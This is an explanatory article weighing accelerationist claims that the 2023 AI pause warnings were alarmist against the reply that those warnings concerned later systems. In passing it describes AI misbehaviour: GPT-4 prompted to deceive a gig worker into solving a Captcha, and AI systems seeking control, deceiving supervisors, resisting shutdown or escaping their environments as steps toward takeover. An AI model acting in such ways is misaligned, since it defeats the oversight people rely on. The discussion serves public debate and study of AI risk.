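# Accelerationist claims that the 2023 AI pause warnings proved alarmist

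## What the 2023 warnings said

In the spring of 2023, a number of AI researchers and executives publicly warned that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and some called for a halt. The best-known appeal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. Critics have since argued that the dangers never came and that the letter and other warnings from that period were alarmist. Writers who believe advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe answer that the warnings were about later and more capable systems.

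The charge of alarmism comes mainly from accelerationists, who believe that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. Many of them sympathise with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement associated with Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and start-up founder who posts as Beff Jezos. Its supporters expect unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, to solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists). Accelerationism is also the name of an older school of political philosophy, whose members wanted to intensify capitalism to transform society, but it has had little influence on the dispute over the pause letter.

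### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam in the company's own tests. The pause letter is dated 22 March and reached the press on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had both advised on the drafting. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists from Google's DeepMind laboratory also signed. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatories.

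Whether a letter like this can prove alarmist depends on the kind of statements in it. A prediction is a claim that something will happen by a certain date, and it is wrong if that date passes without it happening. A conditional warning is a claim that something could happen if AI systems grow more capable. Years without incident are very weak evidence against such a warning until that condition holds, and much stronger evidence afterwards. A precautionary demand is a call to stop until someone has shown that it is safe to go on. Events cannot falsify a demand, but people can argue that it was unreasonable given the evidence at the time, or that obeying it would have done more harm than good.

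The letter opens by warning that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. The footnote to that sentence lists very different works, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a critique of existing language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The institute then complains that laboratories are already in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control.

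"Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive ...", the Future of Life Institute then wrote, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper whose title credits the model with "sparks" of general intelligence. This claim matters a great deal for the later dispute because it describes 2023 and readers could check it that year. The opening sentence had said that human-competitive systems can pose profound risks, so the two sentences together imply that the systems it warned about were already arriving.

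Four questions follow, each beginning "Should we". They are about whether to let machines flood people's sources of information with propaganda and untruth, to automate "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", to develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of civilization. They are phrased as questions about what people ought to choose, but in substance they are closest to conditional warnings, with "might" and "risk" where a forecaster would write "will". Their time horizons also differ. GPT-4 could already write propaganda, but "eventually" sets no date for the replacement of humanity.

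The rest of the letter consists mostly of demands. One is that developers build powerful systems only when there is good reason for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger confidence required when the possible effects are larger. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power behind the most advanced ones. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." Here "now" refers to when review and restraint are needed. The letter gives no year or range of years for a disaster.

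The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, so that systems following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute wanted a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not a pause on AI development in general. It also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

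The letter comes closest to a prediction in its list of measures, where the institute asked for well-resourced institutions to cope with "the dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". The claim is unconditional, but it includes no date and no measure of "dramatic", so anyone who wants to score it has to supply both.

The letter also left "more powerful than GPT-4" vague, and critics noticed. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power. Engineers count this in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a pause could cover every run above some threshold. OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate where the threshold would fall.

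In the same document, the institute made a second undated forecast. It assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match the best humans at almost any task, was possible "and sooner than many expected", but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." It also pointed to harms that existing systems could cause. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing drugs could generate biochemical weapons instead, and OpenAI had documented how a user could prompt GPT-4 to trick a gig worker into solving a Captcha, the test that websites use to keep out bots.

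### Other warnings of that spring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years warning the AI industry about the danger, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he argued that the important issue was what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, not "human-competitive" intelligence, and that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. His central claim was conditional but almost unhedged. He expected that if "somebody builds a too-powerful AI, under present conditions", every human being and all other life on Earth would die shortly afterwards.

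Yudkowsky's demand was correspondingly larger. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could well take thirty years or more. He set no date for the catastrophe, but one passage, about a parent who thinks her young daughter will not get the chance to grow up, implies that he expected it within years rather than generations. He made a narrower claim about GPT-5, that if it were as big a step as GPT-4 had been, nobody would any longer be able to say it was probably not self-aware.

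Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Google at the start of May, came closest to making a prediction. In a Guardian interview that Technology Times republished, he said he had long thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away and now expected it in 5 to 20. He would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred years. Later that month he told a radio interviewer it was "maybe only five years away", according to KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023).

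Hinton's main estimate of five to 20 years, counted from 2023, gives a range of 2028 to 2043, which has not yet begun. That estimate was about capability, and he gave only rough odds of disaster, closer to 50-50 than people would like. In April 2025 he gave a new range of 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044, which is a year later than the first, though he now saw "a good chance" of ten years or less. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* nevertheless presented the new estimate as a significant acceleration.

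Hinton's reasons had to do with how digital systems learn. Many copies of one model can run at once and share what each one learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he also feared that someone would let such systems set their own subgoals. A system with that ability would soon find that gaining more control helps with nearly every other goal. Yet Hinton did not support the pause. He said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, since companies and countries compete.

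The last of the prominent warnings was a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no date, probability or policy. The press release attributes the risk to "advanced, future AI systems", which is more explicit about the future than anything in the pause letter.

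Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement, which was the gravest of the warnings but did not demand a stop. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Altman and Hassabis had not signed the pause letter, and that Musk and Wozniak, who had, did not sign this statement. Meyer suspected that the statement's lack of detail helped attract the executives, because it advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do with it.

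### What the signatories meant

Many people who signed the pause letter supported its demand without much fear of extinction. Two MIT researchers, one of them an undergraduate, used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 expert signatories why they had signed, what worried them most about their field and what they thought should change. Most agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many did not count extinction or comparable catastrophe as their main concern.

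All 37 thought that the rapid development and deployment of advanced AI was inappropriate and potentially very dangerous. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted regulators to act faster or hoped to correct public misconceptions about the technology. They all worried about how many jobs AI would displace and how quickly. Other concerns included convincing falsehoods, people's attachment to chatbots, the misuse of openly available models and the power of a few large companies.

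The study covered only 37 of more than 27,000 signatories, and its published summary gives no percentages for its "many", so it doesn't establish what share of all signatories feared extinction. It does show that a signature is poor evidence of a belief that catastrophe was near. Musk's account also suggests this. In *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, Mollman (2023) quotes him as saying that June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and reports that he had wanted to put his view on record.

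The letter's critics objected for different reasons. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter a collective action problem, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, said the pause was "not plausibly implementable" and called debates about extinction an absurd use of time, Mollman reported. Gebru, whose work the institute had cited in its first footnote, was among those who found the letter sensationalist and thought it drew attention away from problems AI was already causing and toward science fiction. Because these critics wanted more done about AI in the present, accelerationists cannot easily cite them in support.

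### What became of the request

Altman answered the letter at an event at MIT in April 2023. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying: "We are not and won't for some time." He also said that OpenAI was still building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. In early June he said that OpenAI had still not begun training GPT-5, according to Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023).

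For at least part of the proposed six-month pause, OpenAI was not training its next numbered model, for reasons of its own. This fell well short of the public, verifiable halt by all key actors that the institute had requested. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for still larger systems. Models clearly more capable than GPT-4 reached the public later. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and far outdid GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025, almost two years after a six-month pause would have ended.

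## The argument that the warnings proved false

Critics make the charge of alarmism in several forms, and most of them state only part of it. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. In the spring of 2023, prominent people warned that AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 would bring grave harm.
2. AI companies built such systems without a pause.
3. The harm did not come.
4. People whose alarms fail deserve less trust the next time they raise one.

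If all four claims are true, the warnings were wrong and governments should discount similar warnings today. Nobody disputes that the companies kept developing AI. The claim about what people warned of is less certain, because the pause letter's warnings were mostly conditional, and a critic who reads them as a flat prediction of disaster overstates them.

A milder version of the argument can still hold despite that correction. The Future of Life Institute wanted to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 and wrote that the time for restraint was "now", so it must have thought the next models might be dangerous enough to justify stopping. If several generations of models then did little damage, the institute misjudged the urgency, even if it was right that AI could become dangerous one day. The institute's defenders reply that the warnings were about later systems.

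A warning can also be alarmist without being false. Someone who evacuates a city over a one-in-a-million risk is overreacting, even if the disaster then happens. So critics can argue either that the warnings lacked good evidence in 2023 or that events have since refuted them. The best-known accelerationist essay makes the first argument.

### Andreessen's essay

In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). That makes him an accelerationist in the sense used here, and Verdon counts him among e/acc's supporters. Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023).

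Andreessen thought the idea that AI would decide to kill people was a category error. He argued that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He asked those who disagreed, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He said the usual answer was only that nobody could prove the disaster would not happen.

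He also offered explanations of why people issued such warnings anyway. He suspected that some people who build AI confess guilt about it to claim credit for its importance. He also thought that concern about AI risk had become a millenarian cult, a group that expects a sudden transformation of the world that only the devout can bring about or survive. Even if he was right about the cult, the warnings could still be true, since people can hold a true belief for cultish reasons. The cult explanation also fits the letter's signatories poorly, since many of those interviewed by researchers were not mainly worried about extinction.

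Andreessen's remaining explanation was that some people profit from raising the alarm. He borrowed the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from economics. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout reformers supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. In the AI debate, he said, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation that would keep out start-ups and free, openly available models. He also counted some professional AI safety researchers as bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the 2010 banking reform, after which the largest American banks grew even larger.

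This account fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The laboratory heads who signed the statement gave up nothing, whereas the letter would have stopped their most important work, and Altman and Hassabis did not sign it. Andreessen also conceded that the Baptists may be right even when bootleggers use them as cover. He has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in AI companies, including Cognition (a16z, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, 2026), but neither side's motives determine whether its argument is sound.

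Andreessen argued that people who expect mass unemployment wrongly assume a fixed amount of work, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. When machines make goods cheaper, customers have more money to spend on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs. The usual objection is that AI might do those jobs too. Andreessen answered that replacing all human labour would push prices almost to zero and set off an explosion of new industries, which would "employ as many people and AI as they could". But cheap goods do not guarantee jobs for people if AI does the new work better and for less.

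He did accept one danger, that AI would make it easier for bad people to do bad things, so he was not denying every concern in the pause letter, one of which was propaganda. He also could not have judged how the warnings turned out, since he published the essay less than three months after the letter, before any company had released a model clearly more capable than GPT-4.

### Later statements by Andreessen and Verdon

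Andreessen does not appear to have published a later verdict on the 2023 warnings. In 2026 his firm, a16z, reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay, which suggests that he stands by it. In April 2026 he argued that utopians and "doomers" were both too optimistic about the pace of change, according to a16z's summary of an interview. The following month, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he expected the long-term impact of AI to be overwhelmingly positive. He could hold these views about the future whether or not the pause letter was reasonable.

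He told Rogan that artificial general intelligence had already arrived, saying "we crossed that about 3 months ago" (Hale, 2026). This could help the case against the letter because, if he is right, the kind of system that worried many people in 2023 now exists and has not destroyed civilization. But by his own dating it had existed for only a few months, which is a short time in which to test the warnings.

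Verdon came closer to judging the warnings in a mid-2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. He said that "doomers" had expected a human-level system to improve itself overnight because they did not understand optimisation or the physical limits of computation. He was criticising one theory about how AI would develop, and did not say whether the pause letter had proved wrong. When he said "we won, right? At least for now", he meant that his movement had helped to prevent heavy regulation of AI.

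Verdon's main argument in the interview was that fear of AI is self-fulfilling. He calls this "hyperstition". People who keep imagining a disaster steer the world toward it, as when a company that worries about cyberattacks trains a model to be good at them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the view that the fears were baseless, because fear can bring about a dangerous AI only if such an AI is possible. Verdon even told Hsu that Anthropic seemed close to creating a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others. He said that present systems have little or no interest in their own survival, but that this might change. He wants to spread AI power widely through open-source models and competing companies. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks the United States and China would both secretly break it.

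### Appeals to what has happened since

David Shapiro, a YouTuber who writes on Substack as daveshap, states the argument most plainly. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, published two years after the letter, he wrote, "Not only did the Pause fail to happen, but nothing bad happened either." He says he left the AI safety movement because its members could not give him evidence. He shares the accelerationists' argument but does not call himself an accelerationist there.

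Shapiro said the letter's supporters had claimed that a six-month pause would be enough to avert disaster. The institute had asked for at least six months and had not promised that this would be enough. Shapiro also argued that AI had shown no sign of becoming more dangerous as it advanced, that people could easily correct it, and that when researchers did get models to misbehave, they had used artificial set-ups. The last point has some force, since a model's behaviour in a contrived test may not carry over to ordinary use. He also suggested asking Claude and ChatGPT whether they care about human life. This is weaker evidence, because companies train these models to give acceptable answers, so a reassuring reply would be likely whether or not the models were safe.

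David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a more specific argument in an August 2025 post. He wanted American companies to win the AI race, which puts him close to the accelerationists, although he praised competition more than speed. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they depended on a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model repeatedly uses its intelligence to improve itself, soon far surpasses every rival, and becomes a "godlike superintelligence".

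Sacks said the evidence pointed away from a rapid takeoff. The leading models had similar scores on standard tests, and companies kept overtaking each other with new releases, which he thought should be impossible once one of them had achieved such a takeoff. The models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He added that they still could not set their own objectives and that people had to prompt them and check their output. He concluded that a balance of power between many systems was more likely than a single dominant one.

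The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post in full and endorsed it in *David Sacks is correct*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen was pleased with the newly released GPT-5 but thought it counted against the extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. He agreed with Sacks's conclusion about takeoff but did not argue in that piece for developing AI as fast as possible.

Sacks reasonably inferred that a rapid takeoff had not yet happened, since one would probably have put a single developer far ahead, and none was. But this does not rule out a later takeoff, as Sacks accepted: "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." The small distance between competitors also does not show how dangerous they are. Five companies with equally capable models could each lose control of one. Nor did the pause letter rely on one developer pulling far ahead. The institute complained of a race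 between laboratories, which is roughly what Sacks described, although he welcomed it.

In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that AI had become more capable and more widely used in the three years since the letter, "yet humans are still around". It said most "doomers" had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of all human jobs, while unemployment stood at only 4.3%. The group favours markets over central control, but its main argument against a pause is that one would be hard to enforce. Every government and computer firm would have to comply, each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and checking on them would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

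Human survival is a poor test of these warnings, because nobody would be left to report extinction. The absence of smaller disasters would be better evidence. The unemployment figure counts against anyone who expected AI to have caused mass unemployment by then. But the supposed retreat to concerns about jobs is doubtful, because the pause letter had already asked whether to automate "all the jobs", and all 37 signatories in the interview study were worried about lost work. The Internet Governance Project was itself responding to an Anthropic post of 4 June that supported having the option of a pause. Anthropic's reason was that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, might increase the risk of people losing control. The project acknowledged that this was the same underlying concern as in 2023.

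A month earlier, David George, a partner at Andreessen's firm, had called the idea of an AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy", Fortune (2026) reported. Because his claim is about the future as well as the present, low unemployment in 2026 is not enough to confirm it.

### GPT-2 and the record of false alarms

In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026) focused more on whether people who issue warnings about AI deserve to be believed than on whether the warnings of 2023 came true. Sharp, a technology commentator who calls himself a relative outsider, wrote in September 2026 that AI leaders had been fretting over fairly harmless technology for nearly a decade. He does not argue for acceleration, and he accepts that some anxiety about AI is rational.

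His earliest example is GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a small version but held back the full one because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and critics often cite the episode as proof that AI developers exaggerate.

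The GPT-2 case is fair evidence that OpenAI overestimated how much harm the model would do in the short term. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control or extinction, because OpenAI was worried about people misusing the model. The precaution was also modest, since OpenAIDELAYED only one model, for about nine months, while it watched for abuse.

Sharp adds recent warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2019. In 2025, Amodei said that AI could "soon" eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. In September 2026, he said he worried that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sharp thinks such fears ignore people's ability to respond. Biological weapons are hard to make, launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and banks keep backups that are disconnected from the internet.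 These are better reasons for doubt than a list of old mistakes, because they directly address whether an AI could do what people fear.

How much credibility someone should lose over a failed warning depends on what they said. Suppose that in 2023 one person put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% over ten years, spread evenly, and a sceptic put it at zero. The first person would have given about a 97% chance of three quiet years and the sceptic 100%, so three quiet years barely favour the sceptic. If the first person had instead put the chance of catastrophe at 90% within three years, the same quiet period would favour the sceptic by ten to one. The prominent warnings of 2023 mostly came without such numbers, so the people who issued them have lost less credibility than Sharp suggests, but they are also harder to hold to account.

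A list of false alarms about technology can mislead if it leaves out the justified ones, because readers cannot tell how often such alarms turn out to be false. In his essay, Andreessen relied on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about new technology. The critic Alan Jacobs asked in his notes on the essay whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where they were in that archive.

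### Untestable or refuted

Some critics say the warnings are untestable, and others say events have refuted them. The same claim cannot be both, because if no observation could count against it, three uneventful years cannot refute it. Shapiro wrote that nothing bad had happened but also dismissed the fears as speculation about technology that does not exist yet. Sharp called the fears "vague and unfalsifiable" in the same essay where he listed the failures. Each writer is consistent only if his two criticisms are about different claims, and people did make very different kinds of claims.

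| Claim | Which charge fits |
|---|---|
| A "too-powerful" AI would kill everyone (Yudkowsky, 2023) | Untestable in advance, because he gave no measure of "too powerful" |
| AI "will cause" dramatic economic and political disruptions (pause letter, 2023) | Too vague to score, with no date and no measure of "dramatic" |
| AI will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years (Hinton, 2023) | Neither yet, because the period begins in 2028 |
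| One model will rapidly improve itself and leave its rivals behind (the view Sacks attacked) | Refuted for anyone who expected it by August 2025, and open after that |
| People would seriously misuse GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Not borne out by the time of full release |
| AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (Amodei, September 2026) | Neither yet, because the period ends in September 2027 |

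The argument that the warnings proved false is therefore strongest against narrow claims about particular models or dates. Critics who call the warnings untestable have their best case against the broadest claim, that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. To dismiss that claim because the narrow ones failed, critics need a further reason, such as that the same people made both and reasoned badly each time.

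Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis, but his own claims do not meet that standard. He gave no date by which AI would save the world and named no observation that would disprove his claim that AI has no goals. A chess program works reliably toward checkmate without being alive, which counts against his argument that machines cannot have goals because they are not alive. Things without goals can also escape their makers' control, and Andreessen himself mentioned that fire can burn down entire cities. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but still thought that Andreessen had called his opponents names instead of answering them.

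Researchers can't safely test whether an AI would kill everyone, but they can test for the steps that would have to come first, such as deceiving its supervisors, resisting being shut down or breaking out of the environment in which it is supposed to stay. If increasingly capable systems never did these things, even when they had the opportunity and a reason to, that would be evidence against the warnings.

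Andreessen's question about how anyone would recognise the danger zone is harder to dismiss. Computing power, the institute's proposed measure, is only a rough guide to what a system can do. The institute did not name an ability that would make a model too dangerous to build, or a test result that would show it was safe to continue. Leaving these details to the experts who would draft the safety protocols was reasonable, but it left readers in 2023 with no agreed way to tell whether the next model would be dangerous.

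## Whether the warnings were about later systems

Writers who think advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe reply that a few years without one cannot have proved them wrong, because they never predicted disaster from GPT-4 or its immediate successors. This is mostly true of their warnings about extinction and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot readily stop or correct them. It is less true of their warnings about misuse, because some of them said in 2023 that AI was already dangerous in the wrong hands.

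### What people expected of GPT-4

Two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that "GPT-4 probably won't hurt anyone" in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay of 1 March 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander is concerned about AI risk, but he was voicing an objection that OpenAI's supporters might make, that if these models are harmless, the company may as well keep building "fun chatbots" and start worrying later. He did not dispute that the chatbots were harmless, but replied that they "burn timeline", meaning that they use up the time researchers have to learn how to control AI before it becomes dangerous.

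Alexander illustrated this with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions. In 2022 its users expected superintelligence around 2043, which left researchers about twenty years. By the time he wrote, the forecast had moved to 2031, leaving eight, though he thought the users had probably overreacted. On this view, a harmless product can still make a later disaster more likely by drawing money and competitors into the field.

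The same reasoning weakens the milder accelerationist argument that the Future of Life Institute misjudged the urgency. A person could support a pause to gain time for research without thinking the next model would be dangerous. But the institute had called existing systems "human-competitive" and wanted restraint "now", so readers had some reason to think its warnings also covered the next models.

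OpenAI argued that releasing steadily stronger models gives society time to adapt and gives researchers real systems to study. Alexander replied that a company that believed this would wait for people to adapt before each new release, and that OpenAI was not waiting. He wanted ten or twenty years of very slow progress. Even so, his April 2023 remarks on the pause letter, collected in Scene Wiki's *GPT-4*, were lukewarm. He thought the letter's vagueness had let people with quite different worries sign it, and he had begun to fear that a backlash would lead to a permanent ban on AI.

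Testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee that July partly supports the reply. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks by when he expected them. He said bias and misinformation were already present, and that misuse of AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology, might come in two to three years. He described the threat to humanity as a whole from a very autonomous AI as a long-term risk and gave no date for it.

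Yoshua Bengio, who had advised on the pause letter, spoke at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said that human-level AI could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He thought loss of control "could emerge in as little as a few years", but that deliberate misuse was "already a possibility with present systems". He gave the example of non-experts who had coaxed GPT-4 into advising them on how to design dangerous pathogens. The warnings were therefore not only about later systems.

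### The search for failed predictions

Around the end of 2024, an AI safety advocate who kept hearing that the movement had cried wolf asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The advocate judged that none of the replies contained one. This is useful evidence, because people who make the accusation ought to be able to cite such a prediction. But it is limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of the advocate's followers were already sympathetic, and the advocate alone decided what counted as specific.

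Some of the warnings were not clearly limited to later systems. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It described such models as a potential threat to human existence if their goals were badly wrong, and wanted developers to stop work on any that they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta's Llama 2, which the public could already download, had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The society was proposing regulation and did not predict that Llama 2 would kill anyone. But its threshold was low enough to cover models already in public use, which is hard to reconcile with a concern only about later systems.

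Another reply alleged that StopAI, a small protest group, once said that every model above 10²³ FLOP risked a sudden takeoff and human extinction, demanded that companies delete all such models, and later removed the claim from its website. The advocate could not confirm this. If it is true, StopAI did raise a false alarm about existing models, but its claims are poor evidence of what Bengio or Hinton believed.

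Eliezer Yudkowsky is a harder case because he is far more influential. He has repeatedly refused to say when he expects catastrophe, and he thinks an AI could begin improving itself at almost any point. His warning therefore covered every model after GPT-4, including the next one. His refusal to give a date may honestly reflect what he knows, but it leaves other people no date on which to check whether he was wrong.

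### Warnings from 2023 that had dates

A few prominent people did attach dates to their warnings. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, told a television interviewer that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He was talking about cyber and biological weapons. No AI-designed weapon of either kind is known to have killed large numbers of people by June 2025.

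Clifford said in an interview that AI "could" cause mass deaths, so the absence of such deaths does not make him wrong. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* reports that in the same interview he put the arrival of AI smarter than people within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". He later said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. The headlines made a possibility sound close to a forecast, so a reader who relied on them could fairly say in 2025 that the alarm had been false.

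Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, made a bolder claim in the spring of 2023. The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* quotes them as saying that "2024 will be the last human election" because afterwards "whoever has the greater compute power will win". Taken literally, this was wrong, since people still stand and vote in elections. If they only meant that AI would have a large influence on campaigns, the claim is too vague to test.

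Harris and Raskin also gave a presentation before GPT-4's release. It reached an influential audience, including Steve Wozniak, who introduced it and signed the pause letter the same month. The published transcript describes the presentation as showing that "existing A.I. capabilities already pose catastrophic risks to a functional society". This warning was about the AI of early 2023, so defenders of the 2023 warnings cannot say that it was about later systems.

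Amodei's warning about biology is the most careful of those with dates. Anthropic had spent six months testing with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply the knowledge that a person needs to build a biological weapon but cannot find in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 could supply some of it, but unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that models would supply all of it in two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026) "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The absence of an attack therefore does not settle whether he was right. To judge that, one would have to know what the models could do without their safeguards.

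### The drug-dose example

Alexander answered the charge of crying wolf with a story about a doctor, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) carried that December. A patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

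Alexander argues that the doctor never made a failed prediction, because the doctor said that each dose might be dangerous, which is compatible with a safe outcome. In the same essay, Alexander imagines critics who mock safety researchers for worrying about models of 10²³ FLOP, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. He thinks those critics are making the same mistake as the patient.

The story shows that surviving several risks does not refute a cautious warning, but Alexander chose its ending, so it is not evidence that a fatal dose exists. With a real drug, the doctor would have independent grounds for expecting one, since almost any substance is poisonous in a large enough quantity. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems far more capable than people, so risk-concerned researchers have to argue separately that such systems would be dangerous, for example by showing that it is hard to give an AI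 exactly the goals its makers intend.

Each safe dose is also some evidence for the patient's view. It rules out a lower fatal dose, which makes both a higher limit and no limit at all more likely. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader added that society might build up something like tolerance, because people who have practised defending themselves with smaller AI systems may be able to contain larger ones. Another reader replied that this works only if the defending systems are trustworthy and their owners cooperate.

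Whether caution was sensible depends on what would be lost by waiting. The blog World Spirit Sock Puppet illustrates this with the fable of the boy who cried wolf: if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, then up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. That number falls if responding does more harm. Accelerationists think a pause in AI development would delay cures and economic growth, and if they are right about how much harm this would do, far fewer false alarms would be acceptable.

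### Warnings that can be postponed for ever

A reader of Alexander's essay asked how many safe doses it would take before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. This is a serious problem for the reply about later systems. If each new model turns out to be safe and the danger simply moves to the next one, then no number of safe models could ever count against the warning. Three things would give it an end point:

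- **A date.** The advocate who asked for failed predictions accepted that the accusation of crying wolf will be fair if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not emerged by about 2035.
- **A capability threshold.** Someone can say in advance which ability would make a system dangerous. If AI acquires the ability and does no harm, the warning was wrong.
- **Observable precursors.** People can watch for the smaller failures that should come before a disaster, and the incidents of 2026 bear on this directly.

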